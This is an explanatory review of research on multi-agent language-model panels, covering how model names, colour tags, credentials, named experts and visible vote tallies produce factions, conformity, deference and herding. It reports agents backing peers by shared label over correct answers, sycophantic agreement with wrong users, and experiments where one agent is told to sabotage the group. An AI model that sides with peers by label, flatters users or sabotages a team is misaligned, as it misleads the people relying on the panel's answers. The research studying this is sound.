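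Del Giudice and colleagues use the term factionalism when the clusters follow the labels and agents agree more with peers who share their label than with others. All 24 experiments with true or false family names passed the statistical tests for both conditions, across 50 runs each, while none of the 12 without labels did. The table shows the clustering scores for groups of nine with three agents from each family. The scores are measured against the displayed labels or, where there were none, against the true families.

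| What agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| False family names | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Colours matching the families | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Colours cutting across the families | 0.28 | 0.95 |

The factions followed the displayed labels. Under false names, the clusters in these groups matched the true families much less well, with scores of 0.10 and 0.13. The models were unlikely to detect the false names. When asked which family they belonged to, they answered correctly 35% of the time without a label in the prompt, and repeated a false label 78% of the time when given one. In one run, a Qwen model whose prompt called it a GPT agent wrote to its peers that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

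In Leader Election, though, labels that matched the underlying models produced stronger clusters than labels that did not, whether the labels were names or colours. So similarity between copies of a model, which had almost no effect on its own, probably strengthens the clusters once a label has drawn attention to the group.

The clustering score reflects more than persuasion. An agent that writes only to agents in its own model family will build most of its links there, even if those agents are no easier to convince than others. Two agents can also back the same candidate for separate reasons.

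The games probably encourage factions too. Agents have to agree on an arbitrary choice, and at the start only a number and the model label distinguish one peer from another. In Exclusion, removing all the GPT agents first would be a good plan if everyone adopted it. Under the Leader Election prompt, the winner will also speak for the group to humans and relay their orders, which gives an agent some reason to want a leader like itself.

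### Writing style or label?

A model might recognize its relatives by how they write, so Del Giudice and colleagues tested style and labels separately. For style, they measured the probability that each agent's underlying model assigned to the raw messages from groups of 12, without showing it any label. Models assigned slightly higher probability to messages from their own family than to other messages, by at most 0.07 natural-log units per character. This gap depended on the true family, regardless of the labels.

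To measure the effect of labels, they took the exact prompt an agent received before voting and measured how much probability its model gave to each peer's vote. Agents favoured votes from their own model family very little without labels, but once labels were shown, they favoured votes from peers who shared their label. Under false names, this preference followed the false name. The effect varied by model. For example, GPT-OSS showed no such preference in Exclusion with true names.

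The researchers argue that the style gap is too small to explain the factions, but this isn't obvious, because 0.07 units per character adds up to 14 units over a 200-character message. The groups without labels are better evidence that style doesn't explain the factions, because their members could read the same differences in style and did not split.

### What the labels cost

Labels also made groups slower and less successful. The table compares groups without labels to groups with true family names.

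| Task and group size | Success | Average rounds | Tokens generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader Election, 12 agents | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114,000 → 208,000 |
| Exclusion, 12 agents | 82.5% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219,000 → 295,000 |
| GPQA, 9 agents | 81.8% → 75.0% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316,000 → 346,000 |
| GPQA, 12 agents | 72.2% → 64.1% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395,000 → 430,000 |

Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, largely determine what a run costs. In Leader Election, the number of tokens rose faster than the number of rounds, so agents also wrote and reasoned more in each round. The modest rise in rounds for Exclusion understates the delay, because many runs without labels had already reached the 20-round limit. With 25 agents, only 8 of 100 groups without labels succeeded at Exclusion, and no labelled group did.

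The GPQA runs matter most for deliberation because their questions have right answers. Agents discussed a question, stated their own answers and elected a leader, whose answer became the group's. False names lowered the success rate slightly more than true names did, to 72.0% with nine agents and 61.9% with twelve.

However, a run also counted as a failure if the group never elected a leader, and Del Giudice and colleagues do not say how many failures happened this way. In one excerpt, an agent keeps its correct answer but votes for a peer because they share a label, and the election ends in deadlock. Counting the agents' answers instead would have avoided this problem. So the drop of 7 to 8 percentage points shows that labels hurt this procedure, but not necessarily that they made the agents' answers worse.

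In another excerpt, the label seems to change an answer as well. The question asks how many of six stars a certain telescope could detect. A Qwen agent answers three but votes for another Qwen agent that answers two, explaining that "Qwen models are usually reliable". After hearing from two Qwen peers, it changes its own answer to two, which the group submits. Del Giudice and colleagues count this as an error, but Tian and colleagues use the same question as a case study and give two as the correct answer, so one of the papers must be wrong. If two is correct, following the label helped the agent reach the right answer.

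### Seven peers who are all wrong

Soffer and colleagues, whose labels for AI, human, model family and colour groups appeared earlier, used no live discussion. They tested 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. Each model answered a question alone, then saw it again with the answers of seven scripted participants who all chose the same wrong option. Only questions the model had first answered correctly counted.

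Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong option 13.3% of the time. The next table shows the rate when all seven peers shared the model's group label (in-group) or had the other label (out-group).

| Groups | In-group majority | Out-group majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

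Models followed a wrong majority about twice as often when it carried their own label as when it carried an out-group label. Most of this difference came from lower conformity to out-group majorities, which fell by 5.6 percentage points, while conformity to in-group majorities rose by only 3.5.

The 3.1-point rise for a majority from the model's own family was not statistically significant. Ten of the twelve models conformed more, but the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, lowered the average. It conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, far more than any other model, and conformed less under every label. When Soffer and colleagues excluded it, the rise was 4.4 points and significant. This is weak support because they excluded the model after seeing the results, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The direct comparison between a majority from the model's own family and a GPT majority includes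 all twelve models and shows a statistically significant gap of 9.5 points.

GPT was always the out-group in the family test. These fairly small models followed a GPT majority about half as often as an unlabelled one. If they deferred to GPT because of its reputation, they should have followed the GPT majority more often.

The discount did not extend to human majorities, which models followed about as often as unlabelled ones. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may teach models to give weight to human input, or that models already treat unlabelled study participants as human. The second explanation seems simpler, and it would mean that the unlabelled condition was not a fully neutral baseline.

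Two features of the study's design limit what it shows about deliberation. The peers gave only a letter as their answer, with no reasons, so the model had almost nothing but the label to judge them by. The majority was also always wrong, so distrust of the out-group looks like an improvement, but the same distrust would make a model reject a correction when its peers are right.

### When the dissenter has the wrong label

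In some runs, one of the seven peers gave the right answer. A dissenter with the same label as the wrong majority hardly changed conformity, but one with a different label strengthened the effect of the majority's label. Conformity to an in-group majority rose from 16.7% to 21.4% when an out-group peer gave the right answer, even though one fewer peer was wrong. Conformity to an out-group majority fell from 7.6% to 5.2% when the dissenter came from the in-group.

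A dissenter with a different label may remind the model that there are two sides. When all seven peers carry the model's own label, only a sentence in the prompt mentions the other group. Whatever the cause, this effect is bad for a panel with models from several developers, where the one agent with the right answer may well have a different name from the rest. The effect also occurs when the dissenter is human. Models followed six wrong AI peers 20.0% of the time when one human was right, compared with 17.4% when all seven peers were AIs and all were wrong.

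### Credentials

A group label says whether a peer is like the reader. A credential says that the peer is better in some way. Soffer and colleagues separated the two by labelling peers as safety-audited or unaudited, or as safety-aligned or unaligned. They also varied what the prompt told the model about its own status. These are the rates of conformity to a wrong majority, averaged over both kinds of credential:

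| The model's own status | Majority has the credential | Majority lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not mentioned | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

The middle row isolates the effect of reputation, because a model with no information about its own status belongs to neither group. The credential still tripled conformity there. The other two rows allow a rough comparison of reputation with group membership. On average across them, the credential adds about 14 percentage points to conformity, and sharing the majority's status adds about 7. Even models without the credential followed peers who had it more than peers who also lacked it.

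The credential was a single sentence that the model couldn't check, and passing a safety audit is little evidence of knowing chemistry. The credential also made honest dissent backfire. When the model and the wrong majority both had the credential and the one correct peer lacked it, conformity reached 35.8%, the highest average rate for any combination of labels.

### Does reasoning remove the effect?

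Soffer and colleagues repeated the group tests, but not the credential tests, with models told to explain their reasoning before answering. Conformity without labels fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. It was 8.1% with an in-group majority and 5.6% with an out-group majority, and neither average differed significantly from the unlabelled rate. On average, models also no longer followed an in-group majority more when the correct peer had an out-group label.

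The paper concludes that reasoning neutralizes both in-group favouritism and distrust of the out-group, but its direct comparison suggests that reasoning only reduces them. It removed roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gap between in-group and out-group majorities. The remaining gap was 2.4 points on average and 3.3 points for model families, and both are statistically significant.

Reasoning also didn't stop the factions that Del Giudice and colleagues observed. Their agents often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before a vote and still sided with their label. Reasoning probably helps most when a model can check the answer itself, as it could on questions it had already solved alone. It can't do that when choosing a leader. On the GPQA questions, agents could at least try to check the answer, but they still had to decide whom to back.

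### The same experiment with people

The group tests follow an experiment on people in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), which added group membership to Asch's line test. The experimenters' assistants posed either as fellow psychology students or as students of ancient history, according to *Studies of conformity* (2019), a set of teaching notes from Psychology Rocks. Soffer and colleagues report that subjects conformed 58% of the time with the in-group and 8% with the out-group, against a baseline of 32%.

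The 32% baseline needs care because it is Asch's result from decades earlier. Comparing the two groups is safer, and shows a gap of 50 percentage points in people and 9 in models.

But the 58% and 8% are rates for answers given in public. Abrams and colleagues found that in-group influence fell and out-group influence rose when subjects answered privately. So part of the human gap came from having an audience. The models had no audience, because their scripted peers never reacted to them. Their 9-point gap would be better compared with the narrower gap in humans' private answers.

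### Reputation or any shared tag?

Most of the group effects don't require reputation. Colours split agents into factions about as well as family names did, more strongly in Exclusion and less strongly in Leader Election. In the tests by Soffer and colleagues, the gap between in-group and out-group was larger for blue and green (12.2 points) than for model families (9.5 points). Swapping the two colours made no difference, so a preference for one colour doesn't explain the gap.

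Research on people suggests a similar effect. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) reviews classic experiments suggesting that people favour their in-group more because they have been sorted into categories than because they are actually similar. Spears defends a theory that people follow their group partly because they expect it to be right. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the same habit from human writing, but neither of these experiments tests where it comes from.

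The credential test shows that reputation has an effect of its own, but it is less clear whether the names of real models do. In the panel run by Tian and colleagues, no two agents shared a name, so GPT-5's extra wins can't have come from GPT models favoring one another. They could have come from GPT-5 recognizing itself, from the other models deferring to its name, or from the tie-break. An experimenter could test these explanations by swapping the names, so that GPT-5's answers appear as Claude's and vice versa.

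Pseudonyms look much safer than shared tags. The groups that Del Giudice and colleagues call unlabelled still used names like "agent_3" and did not split. The splits came from tags that some agents shared and others did not. If four models from four developers debate the case of the infant with diarrhoea, real names give every agent three out-group peers and no allies. Each agent would probably hold on to its own answer more firmly, which would fit the increase in self-voting that Tian and colleagues found.

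### Newer commercial models

The clearest results about labels come from open-weight models, many of them small or old. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, apparently the newest commercial models in any published test of naming, along with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three agents, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, rate political statements for their arguments, their respect for others and their emotional appeal. If their scores differ enough, each agent reads the other two's scores and reasons and may revise its own. The study measures how many points, on a scale from −2 to 2, agents move towards the average of their peers.

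Hiding names only in this exchange changed the average movement by less than 0.02 points, both on single-model panels and on a mixed panel of all three models. With the name of the model that supplied background facts also hidden, agents moved 0.03 points less on the Claude panel, 0.04 less on the Gemini panel and 0.09 less on the GPT panel, but 0.03 more on the mixed panel. None of these differences was statistically significant.

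The study nevertheless concludes that visible names make agents more sycophantic on single-model panels and less sycophantic on mixed panels. This is hard to accept because its two runs with visible names and identical settings differed by 0.06 points for the Gemini panel and 0.04 for the mixed panel, more than the effect of hiding the names. Only the GPT panel's effect was clearly larger than this variation between runs.

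These models may be less sensitive to names, or the task may have hidden the effect, since each agent had instructions to defend a fixed point of view. The statements also had no correct rating, so the study can't show whether names made the panel more or less accurate. Among the models that Soffer and colleagues tested, larger ones conformed less to a wrong majority when they reasoned first, mainly because they could solve more of the questions themselves. If that trend continues, the strongest models of late 2026 should rarely adopt a wrong answer because of its label on questions they find easy. On questions at the limit of their ability, they may still judge an answer by who gave it.

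## Do agents defer to a model they are told is stronger, and should they?

The best argument for showing names is that a model's track record gives an agent a reason to trust it more or less than its peers, which blue and green labels do not. A result from voting theory makes this argument precise.

### How much a better voter should count

Suppose several voters choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. They decide independently, and whoever counts the votes knows each voter's accuracy, p. Nitzan and Paroush studied this problem in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), where one example is a firm run by three department heads. They proved, as *Ranking of weighted majority rules* recounts, that the best rule is always a weighted vote with these weights:

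Weight = log(p / (1 − p))

The weights follow from Bayes' rule. A voter who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to back an option when it is right as when it is wrong, so that vote multiplies the odds that the option is right by nine. Each further independent vote multiplies the odds again, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum of the weights.

If three voters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, a simple majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than the strong voter alone. That total includes the cases where all three are right (32.4%), where the strong voter and exactly one weak voter are right (43.2%), and where only the two weak voters are right (3.6%). The optimal weights, using natural logarithms, are 2.20 for the strong voter and 0.41 for each weak one. With these weights, the strong voter outweighs the other two together and decides every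 case, so the group is right 90% of the time.

The best voter can still be outweighed, though. Two voters who are each right 75% of the time exactly balance one who is right 90% of the time. Two at 80% outweigh it, and a simple majority of those three is right 92.8% of the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more options, because wrong votes are more likely to scatter. With two options, a 90% voter opposed by two 60% voters is still right with odds of 4 to 1. With four options and evenly spread errors, the odds favour its answer over theirs by only 4 to 3.

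Only the aggregator needs to know which model gave which answer in order to weight the votes. The weighting assumes that votes are independent, and showing names to the voters could violate that assumption. The aggregator should apply the weights to the answers that agents gave before reading one another's. It also needs each model's accuracy measured on similar questions, and it will overstate the evidence from agreement if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

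So a track record justifies telling the aggregator which model said what. Telling the agents too makes sense only if it helps them reach better answers through discussion than a weighted vote would.

### Teams with a named expert

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested what agents do with such information. They put four agents in a team without assigning roles. Each agent answered alone and then told the others its answer. The agents discussed the problem for four rounds, speaking in random order and seeing every message. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority answer became the team's.

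Three of the tasks come from research on human groups. In NASA Moon Survival and Lost at Sea, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a yacht fire. In Student Body President, it ranked four candidates, and the facts every agent had pointed to the wrong order. In the main version of each task, one agent also received the expert reasoning or the hidden facts that lead to the right order. Teams had only Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, only GPT-4o-mini agents, or two of each. Both are small models from 2024.

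The error is the sum of how many places each item is from its correct position. A random order would average an error of about 75 for 15 items and 5 for four candidates.

| Task | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Expert alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NASA Moon Survival | 25.1 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Lost at Sea | 31.8 | 30.6 | 20.0 |
| Student Body President | 6.1 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

Pappu and colleagues split a team's shortfall against its expert into two parts. The identification gap is how much the team improves when told who the expert is. The leveraging gap is how far the team still falls short of the expert after being told. On the two survival tasks, the teams' main problem was making use of the expert. The leveraging gap was nearly 11 points on both tasks, while the identification gap was about zero on one and about one point on the other.

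Naming helped more in the election task, where unnamed teams did worse than a random order because the shared facts misled them. It helped most when the hidden facts were spread over the whole team and the prompt listed which agent knew about which candidate. The team's error was then 17% higher than that of a single agent with all the facts, compared with 66% higher without the list. Agents may find it easier to use information about who knows what than about who is best overall.

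The prompt that named the expert told every agent to adopt the expert's complete ranking, propose a change only for a specific reason, and avoid averaging, so vague instructions don't explain the loss. Discussion alone doesn't explain it either, because when all four agents had the expert information, the team's error on the moon task was 16.2, close to the 15.0 of a single expert.

An automatic search found a more successful prompt, which called copying the expert's ranking exactly "the safest strategy". The team's error on the moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. Pappu and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation is the bottleneck, since a team that copies has no use for discussion. But the new prompt closed two thirds of the gap between the team and the expert, so these agents can defer to an expert if the instruction is blunt enough.

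### Meeting the expert halfway

In one moon-task transcript, the expert declined to rank a portable heating unit higher, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent agreed that the expert had "valid points" but then proposed eighth place as a compromise, treating the expert's view as one opinion to average with the rest.

Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in 30 conversations per task, all with a named expert. Two people checked 50 conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. Teams whose members proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert, with a correlation of 0.55 on the moon task and 0.69 on the election task. Teams whose members deferred more came closer to matching the expert. Teams also did worse when the expert gave ground. The pattern was the same on Lost at Sea but was not statistically significant.

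These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the errors. A team that starts further from the expert's ranking has more to compromise about and will probably end up with a larger error anyway. Compromise is still a plausible cause, because averaging a good ranking with three worse ones usually gives one of intermediate quality.

Among teams of two, four and eight with one expert, larger teams fell further short of their expert on all three tasks, whether or not the prompt named the expert. Some of this loss occurs because the expert has half the final votes in a team of two but an eighth in a team of eight. An aggregator that gave the expert's vote more weight would avoid that part of the loss.

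Human teams reportedly do better. Pappu and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s and 2002 in which groups matched their best member once they knew who it was. They tested no human teams themselves, so the comparison is between separate experiments.

They suggest that models compromise because developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not test this. Kumarappan and Mujoo found in *Not Just RLHF* that base models, which have not yet had that training, gave up right answers under peer pressure much as the finished versions did, and that the later training partly reduced the problem. This casts doubt on the explanation, but it could still hold for rankings, because giving in to a wrong group is different from bargaining with a right expert.

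### What the benchmark losses measure

Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of four different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. Their abstract reports losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is", but the published range, 6.3% to 41.1%, comes from teams that did not know who the expert was. Pappu and colleagues also measured these losses against a score that counts a question as solved if any of the four models got it right alone, which is higher than the best member's score.

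| Benchmark | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Best single model | At least one model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA | 76.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 36.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

With a named expert, teams beat their best single model on four of the five benchmarks. They fell 4% to 24% short of the last column, which counts a question as correct if any agent answered it correctly. That gap overstates the teams' failure because the last column includes lucky guesses. Four agents guessing at random on four-option questions would produce at least one right answer 68% of the time, but the team couldn't know which guess was right.

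The researchers used the answer key to choose the expert in these runs, so the label was much more reliable than any real track record, and nobody running a real panel could supply it. For each question, they picked the expert from the models that had answered correctly, and used the most accurate model only if none had. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the prompt also told agents that the expert's first answer was "known to be correct for this question".

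The gains of 7 to 12 points on four benchmarks therefore show that agents often follow a named peer that is right. No run had a named expert that was wrong while another model was right, so the results don't show how agents would respond to a label that is right only most of the time. When agents used standard debate instead of open discussion, naming the expert raised accuracy by only about two points on average, and accuracy fell from 26% to 23% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

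Naming an expert may have helped more here than on the survival tasks because most of these questions leave no room for compromise. Agents can agree to put a heating unit eighth when ranking survival items, but they can't choose an answer halfway between B and D. The teams here also contained stronger models, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

### A doctor in name only

Choi and colleagues tested whether anonymization stops agents from following an expert. Copies of Qwen 7B answered medical questions under different personas, and the researchers treated the Doctor as the expert and a general Assistant as the comparison. Agents that disagreed with the Doctor adopted its answer 52.2% of the time with standard prompts and 34.8% of the time with anonymized ones. For the Assistant, the rate fell from 64.3% to 42.9%. Both rates fell by about a third, so anonymization did not weaken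 the Doctor's influence more than the Assistant's.

This is weak evidence that anonymity is harmless. As Choi and colleagues acknowledge, the two personas were about equally accurate, at roughly 80%, so anonymity hid no real difference in expertise. The standard prompt they print also labels a peer's answer only as "Agent Opinion 1". If they used that prompt here, agents never learned that the answer came from a doctor, and the test did not measure deference to the title.

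The samples may also have been tiny. The four rates match 12/23 and 8/23 for the Doctor, and 9/14 and 6/14 for the Assistant. Larger samples could give the same decimals, but if these are the real counts, the identical drops come from a difference of four answers for the Doctor and three for the Assistant.

Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be a helpful clue when it reflects real differences in expertise. They say their aim is to separate its influence from the influence of the arguments.

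### When reliability labels helped

In *Too Polite to Disagree* (Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues, 2026), agents made better use of a narrower kind of information. A user asserts a wrong answer to an MMLU question, and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judge whether the user is correct. Each model first answers alone, then sees the others' one-word verdicts over several rounds and may change its own. The group's verdict is the majority verdict at the end.

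In some runs, the prompt also ranked the peers from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic". The researchers based the ranking on how often each model had endorsed a user's wrong answer on a separate set of questions. The best version of these labels raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points compared with no labels. Llama 3B gained the most, at 22 points. The same rankings also raised accuracy by 14 points on 15 subjects that the researchers had not used to make them.

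The labels changed whom some agents followed. Llama 8B was the source of 21% of the verdicts that Llama 3B switched to without labels, but only 10% with them. Qwen 14B, however, kept its influence over most peers, even though it had agreed with wrong users more than any other model when tested alone. If its label was as poor as that record suggests, the improvement can't have come only from agents ignoring sycophantic peers.

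Part of the effect may have come from the wording. The explanation of the labels mentioned "the user's incorrect stance", and the user was wrong on every question, so an agent that took the hint and always disagreed with the user would have scored 100%. Randomly assigned labels also tended to make agents less sycophantic, though by less than the real ones, which fits this explanation. Including questions on which the user is right would test it.

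Even so, the real rankings generally beat the random ones, which suggests that agents used the information in them. Model names were already visible in the runs without labels, so a bare name like "llama8b" evidently did not give agents the information they needed. Rankings based on accuracy gave mixed results, but the prompt still presented them as levels of sycophancy, so this wasn't a fair test of labeling peers by track record. The agents also saw only one-word messages from their peers, with no arguments to read, and a label is likely to matter most in that case.

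### Stronger peers without labels

Agents can also learn from a stronger peer without knowing that it is stronger. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna et al., 2026) compared panels of three copies of one model with panels in which a different model replaced one copy. The panels used standard debate, and the published procedure does not label models by strength.

The researchers measured the newcomer's advantage, meaning its accuracy minus that of the original model. They also measured reception, the chance that an agent with a wrong answer ends up right after the first exchange if the newcomer started out right. The improvement in the original agents' accuracy, compared with agents in a panel of copies, was roughly proportional to the product of the two:

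Gain ≈ κ × advantage × reception

Here κ is a constant close to one, and a negative advantage counts as zero. The average gain was 9.6 points over six pairings with a stronger newcomer and 0.5 points over three pairings with a weaker one. Nilayam and colleagues point out that the fit is close partly because both sides of the formula depend on the same corrected answers.

In a more convincing test, two Qwen 7B agents worked on hard maths problems, first with Gemma 3 12B and then with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The added model's advantage rose from 9.1 to 21.5 points and the gain roughly doubled, from 7.9 to 16.9 points, but reception barely changed, from 62% to 60%. The Qwen agents were no more likely to follow the stronger model. It helped them more because it was right more often on problems they had got wrong.

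A weaker peer can do as much harm as good. Qwen 7B was 10.8 points less accurate than the two Gemma agents it joined on questions that require combining several facts, but they still adopted its right answers 62.5% of the time. With Qwen present, the share of wrong answers that the Gemma agents corrected rose by 9.7 points, but the share of right answers that they lost rose by 9.3 points, leaving a net gain of about one point. A track record might have helped, but only if the agents had used it to reject Qwen's errors while keeping its corrections.

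The losses were larger in experiments by Wynn and colleagues, who also showed the agents no labels for strength. A group of two Llama agents and one weaker Mistral agent lost 7 to 8 points through debate on each of three tests. Groups of three Llama agents lost 3 to 4 points on the same tests, so the Mistral agent accounts for only about half of the mixed group's loss.

A model's solo accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how much it helps a group. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared each model's solo score with its contribution to groups, and found no significant relationship in 12 of 15 combinations of model pool and method. Solo accuracy may still matter, since a weak relationship is hard to detect among a few models, but the result suggests measuring a model's record in the kind of group that will use it. Collaboration can also make the stronger model less accurate. In *COMED* (2026),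 it changed slightly more of a medical specialist model's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Following the label or the argument

An agent that adopts a stronger peer's answer may be deferring to the peer's reputation or responding to a better argument. Only deference depends on showing which model gave the answer. None of these studies fully separates the two, but together they offer some clues.

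In the panels without strength labels, the content of an answer affected whether agents adopted it. On the maths problems, Qwen agents that were wrong adopted a right answer about 60% of the time. When they were right and the newcomer had instructions to defend a wrong answer, they gave in only 3% to 6% of the time after the first exchange. Following the majority can't explain this difference, because each Qwen agent usually had a copy of itself agreeing with it in both situations. But Nilayam and colleagues caution that an agent may adopt a final answer without following the reasoning behind it. They propose showing agents the answer alone, the reasoning alone, or both.

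Labels alone can also sway agents strongly. In tests by Soffer and colleagues, unverified safety credentials tripled conformity to a wrong majority that gave only answer letters. The moon teams, by contrast, listened too little to a real expert. In those teams, one expert faced three colleagues with their own views and arguments, while all seven peers in the credential test agreed. Agents seem most likely to rely on a label when they have little other information.

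An experimenter could separate the influence of reputation from that of argument quality by showing agents the same argument with its author labeled stronger, weaker or neither, and repeating this with flawed arguments. An agent that accepts an obvious error because its author is labeled stronger is deferring to reputation. If an agent accepts good arguments under any label, it doesn't need to know who wrote them.

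An agent that can't check an argument itself has good reason to follow a much more accurate peer. But a designer who knows which model is that much better can often skip the panel. In five settings where Nilayam and colleagues could make the comparison, the panel's majority answer was never more accurate than the influential member's best result in that panel. Across nine pairings with a stronger newcomer, the full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as asking the stronger model once, and it beat that single answer in only three pairings. Some panel members gave right answers that the majority discarded, so a better way to choose the final answer could still make panels worthwhile.

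### If the trusted agent is wrong on purpose

Teams' habit of averaging their members' views may protect them from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one member of a team the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the group, the team's error hardly changed on either survival task. They suggest that compromise dilutes a saboteur's influence as well as an expert's. The evidence is limited, with three runs per condition and no real expert on the team.

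A strong model did much more damage in the panels that Nilayam and colleagues studied. With honest help from GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen agents finished the maths debate 21.4 points above a panel of Qwen copies. When GPT-OSS was told to defend a plausible wrong answer, they finished 6.2 points below that panel. Changing GPT-OSS's role therefore lowered the agents' final result by 27.6 points, even though they resisted well in the first exchange.

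The two results may differ because a plausible wrong answer to a maths problem is harder to spot than an absurd packing list for the moon. In both experiments, the other agents' prompts contained no instruction to trust the saboteur. A label that makes agents copy the expert would remove whatever protection averaging provides, and a mistaken or dishonest expert could then decide the answer alone.

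## Does showing the majority position cause herding?

Agents can still see how many others gave each answer after the names are removed. An agent that disagrees with A and reads "Answer from an agent: A" three times can see that it is outnumbered. Soffer and colleagues found that models sometimes went along with a wrong majority even when it had no group label. So a designer who wants agents to stay independent has to decide whether to show the counts as well as whether to show the names.

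### How two votes can settle the rest

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that reasonable people deciding one after another can end up copying a mistake. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as starting when an agent's best choice no longer depends on its private evidence.

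Suppose agents choose between A and B, which are equally likely to be right. Each agent has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right option 70% of the time. The agents vote in turn, and each sees the earlier votes but not the evidence behind them. If the earlier votes and an agent's own evidence balance, the agent votes with its own evidence, as in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025).

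The first agent votes according to its evidence. So does the second, because even if its evidence points the other way, the two sides balance. The first two votes therefore reveal both pieces of evidence, with these probabilities:

- Both votes right: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- Both votes wrong: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- One of each: 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42

If the votes split, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first. If both votes are for A, the third agent should vote A even if its own evidence points to B, because it has two pieces of evidence for A and one for B. In that situation A is right 70% of the time. But the third agent would have voted A whatever its evidence, so its vote gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent faces the same choice and also votes A, and so does every agent after it.

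Each pair of votes either starts a cascade or returns the group to where it began. The chance that the cascade is wrong is therefore:

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 15.5%

This figure stays the same however many agents follow. By contrast, the majority of nine independent agents is wrong about 9.9% of the time, and with 25 agents the error falls below 2%. An unlimited number of agents voting publicly in turn does only slightly better than the majority of five independent agents, which is wrong 16.3% of the time.

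The result depends somewhat on what undecided agents do. In the survey's version they toss a coin, so the second vote is a less reliable sign of the second agent's evidence, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 25%. Language models may not follow either rule, but *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) proves that if they combine evidence in roughly this Bayesian way, they start to herd after a finite number of votes.

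Herding comes from sharing votes without evidence. If each agent also passed on its evidence, the last agent in line would have all the group's evidence. In the infant case, an agent that explains why cow's-milk formula points to lactase deficiency gives the next agent reasoning to check, which a tally of "B two, A one" does not.

### A running tally

Tian and colleagues also tested showing their four-model panel a running vote tally. The answer that received the first vote won on 54.1% of the GPQA questions when the tally was hidden and on 67.8% when agents could see it. If we treat the runs as independent samples of 198 questions, the difference is about 2.8 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

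The increase was largest for GPT-5, from 40% to 80%, though such round figures may come from only a few questions. In the logs, agents also cited the vote count directly as a reason for choosing an answer. One favoured an answer partly because it "has already received the majority of votes".

The first vote may go to the best answer, so the 54.1% is not in itself evidence of herding. The increase is better evidence, but the count may not be its only cause. The display also showed which pseudonymous agent had cast each vote and the reasons it gave, and a good reason from an early voter could have persuaded the others. Showing only the count would have isolated its effect.

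Tian and colleagues report no accuracy for the run with the visible tally, so the extra wins may have gone to right or wrong answers. Their main benchmark run gives some reason for concern, because the right answers that the panel failed to choose usually came from a single agent, which would look most isolated in a visible tally. The panel failed on about 25 GPQA questions. At least one agent had the right answer on 16 of these, but two or more agents had it on only about five.

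### Popular songs

In the Music Lab experiment (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), participants could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some chose without seeing what others had done. The rest were split among eight parallel "worlds" and saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated this with 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing counts, and 16 groups of 720 agents chose in turn with counts visible. Each agent looked at 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. Half of the groups that saw counts also saw the most recommended titles listed first.

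To measure herding, the researchers compared each song's share of recommendations with and without counts:

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

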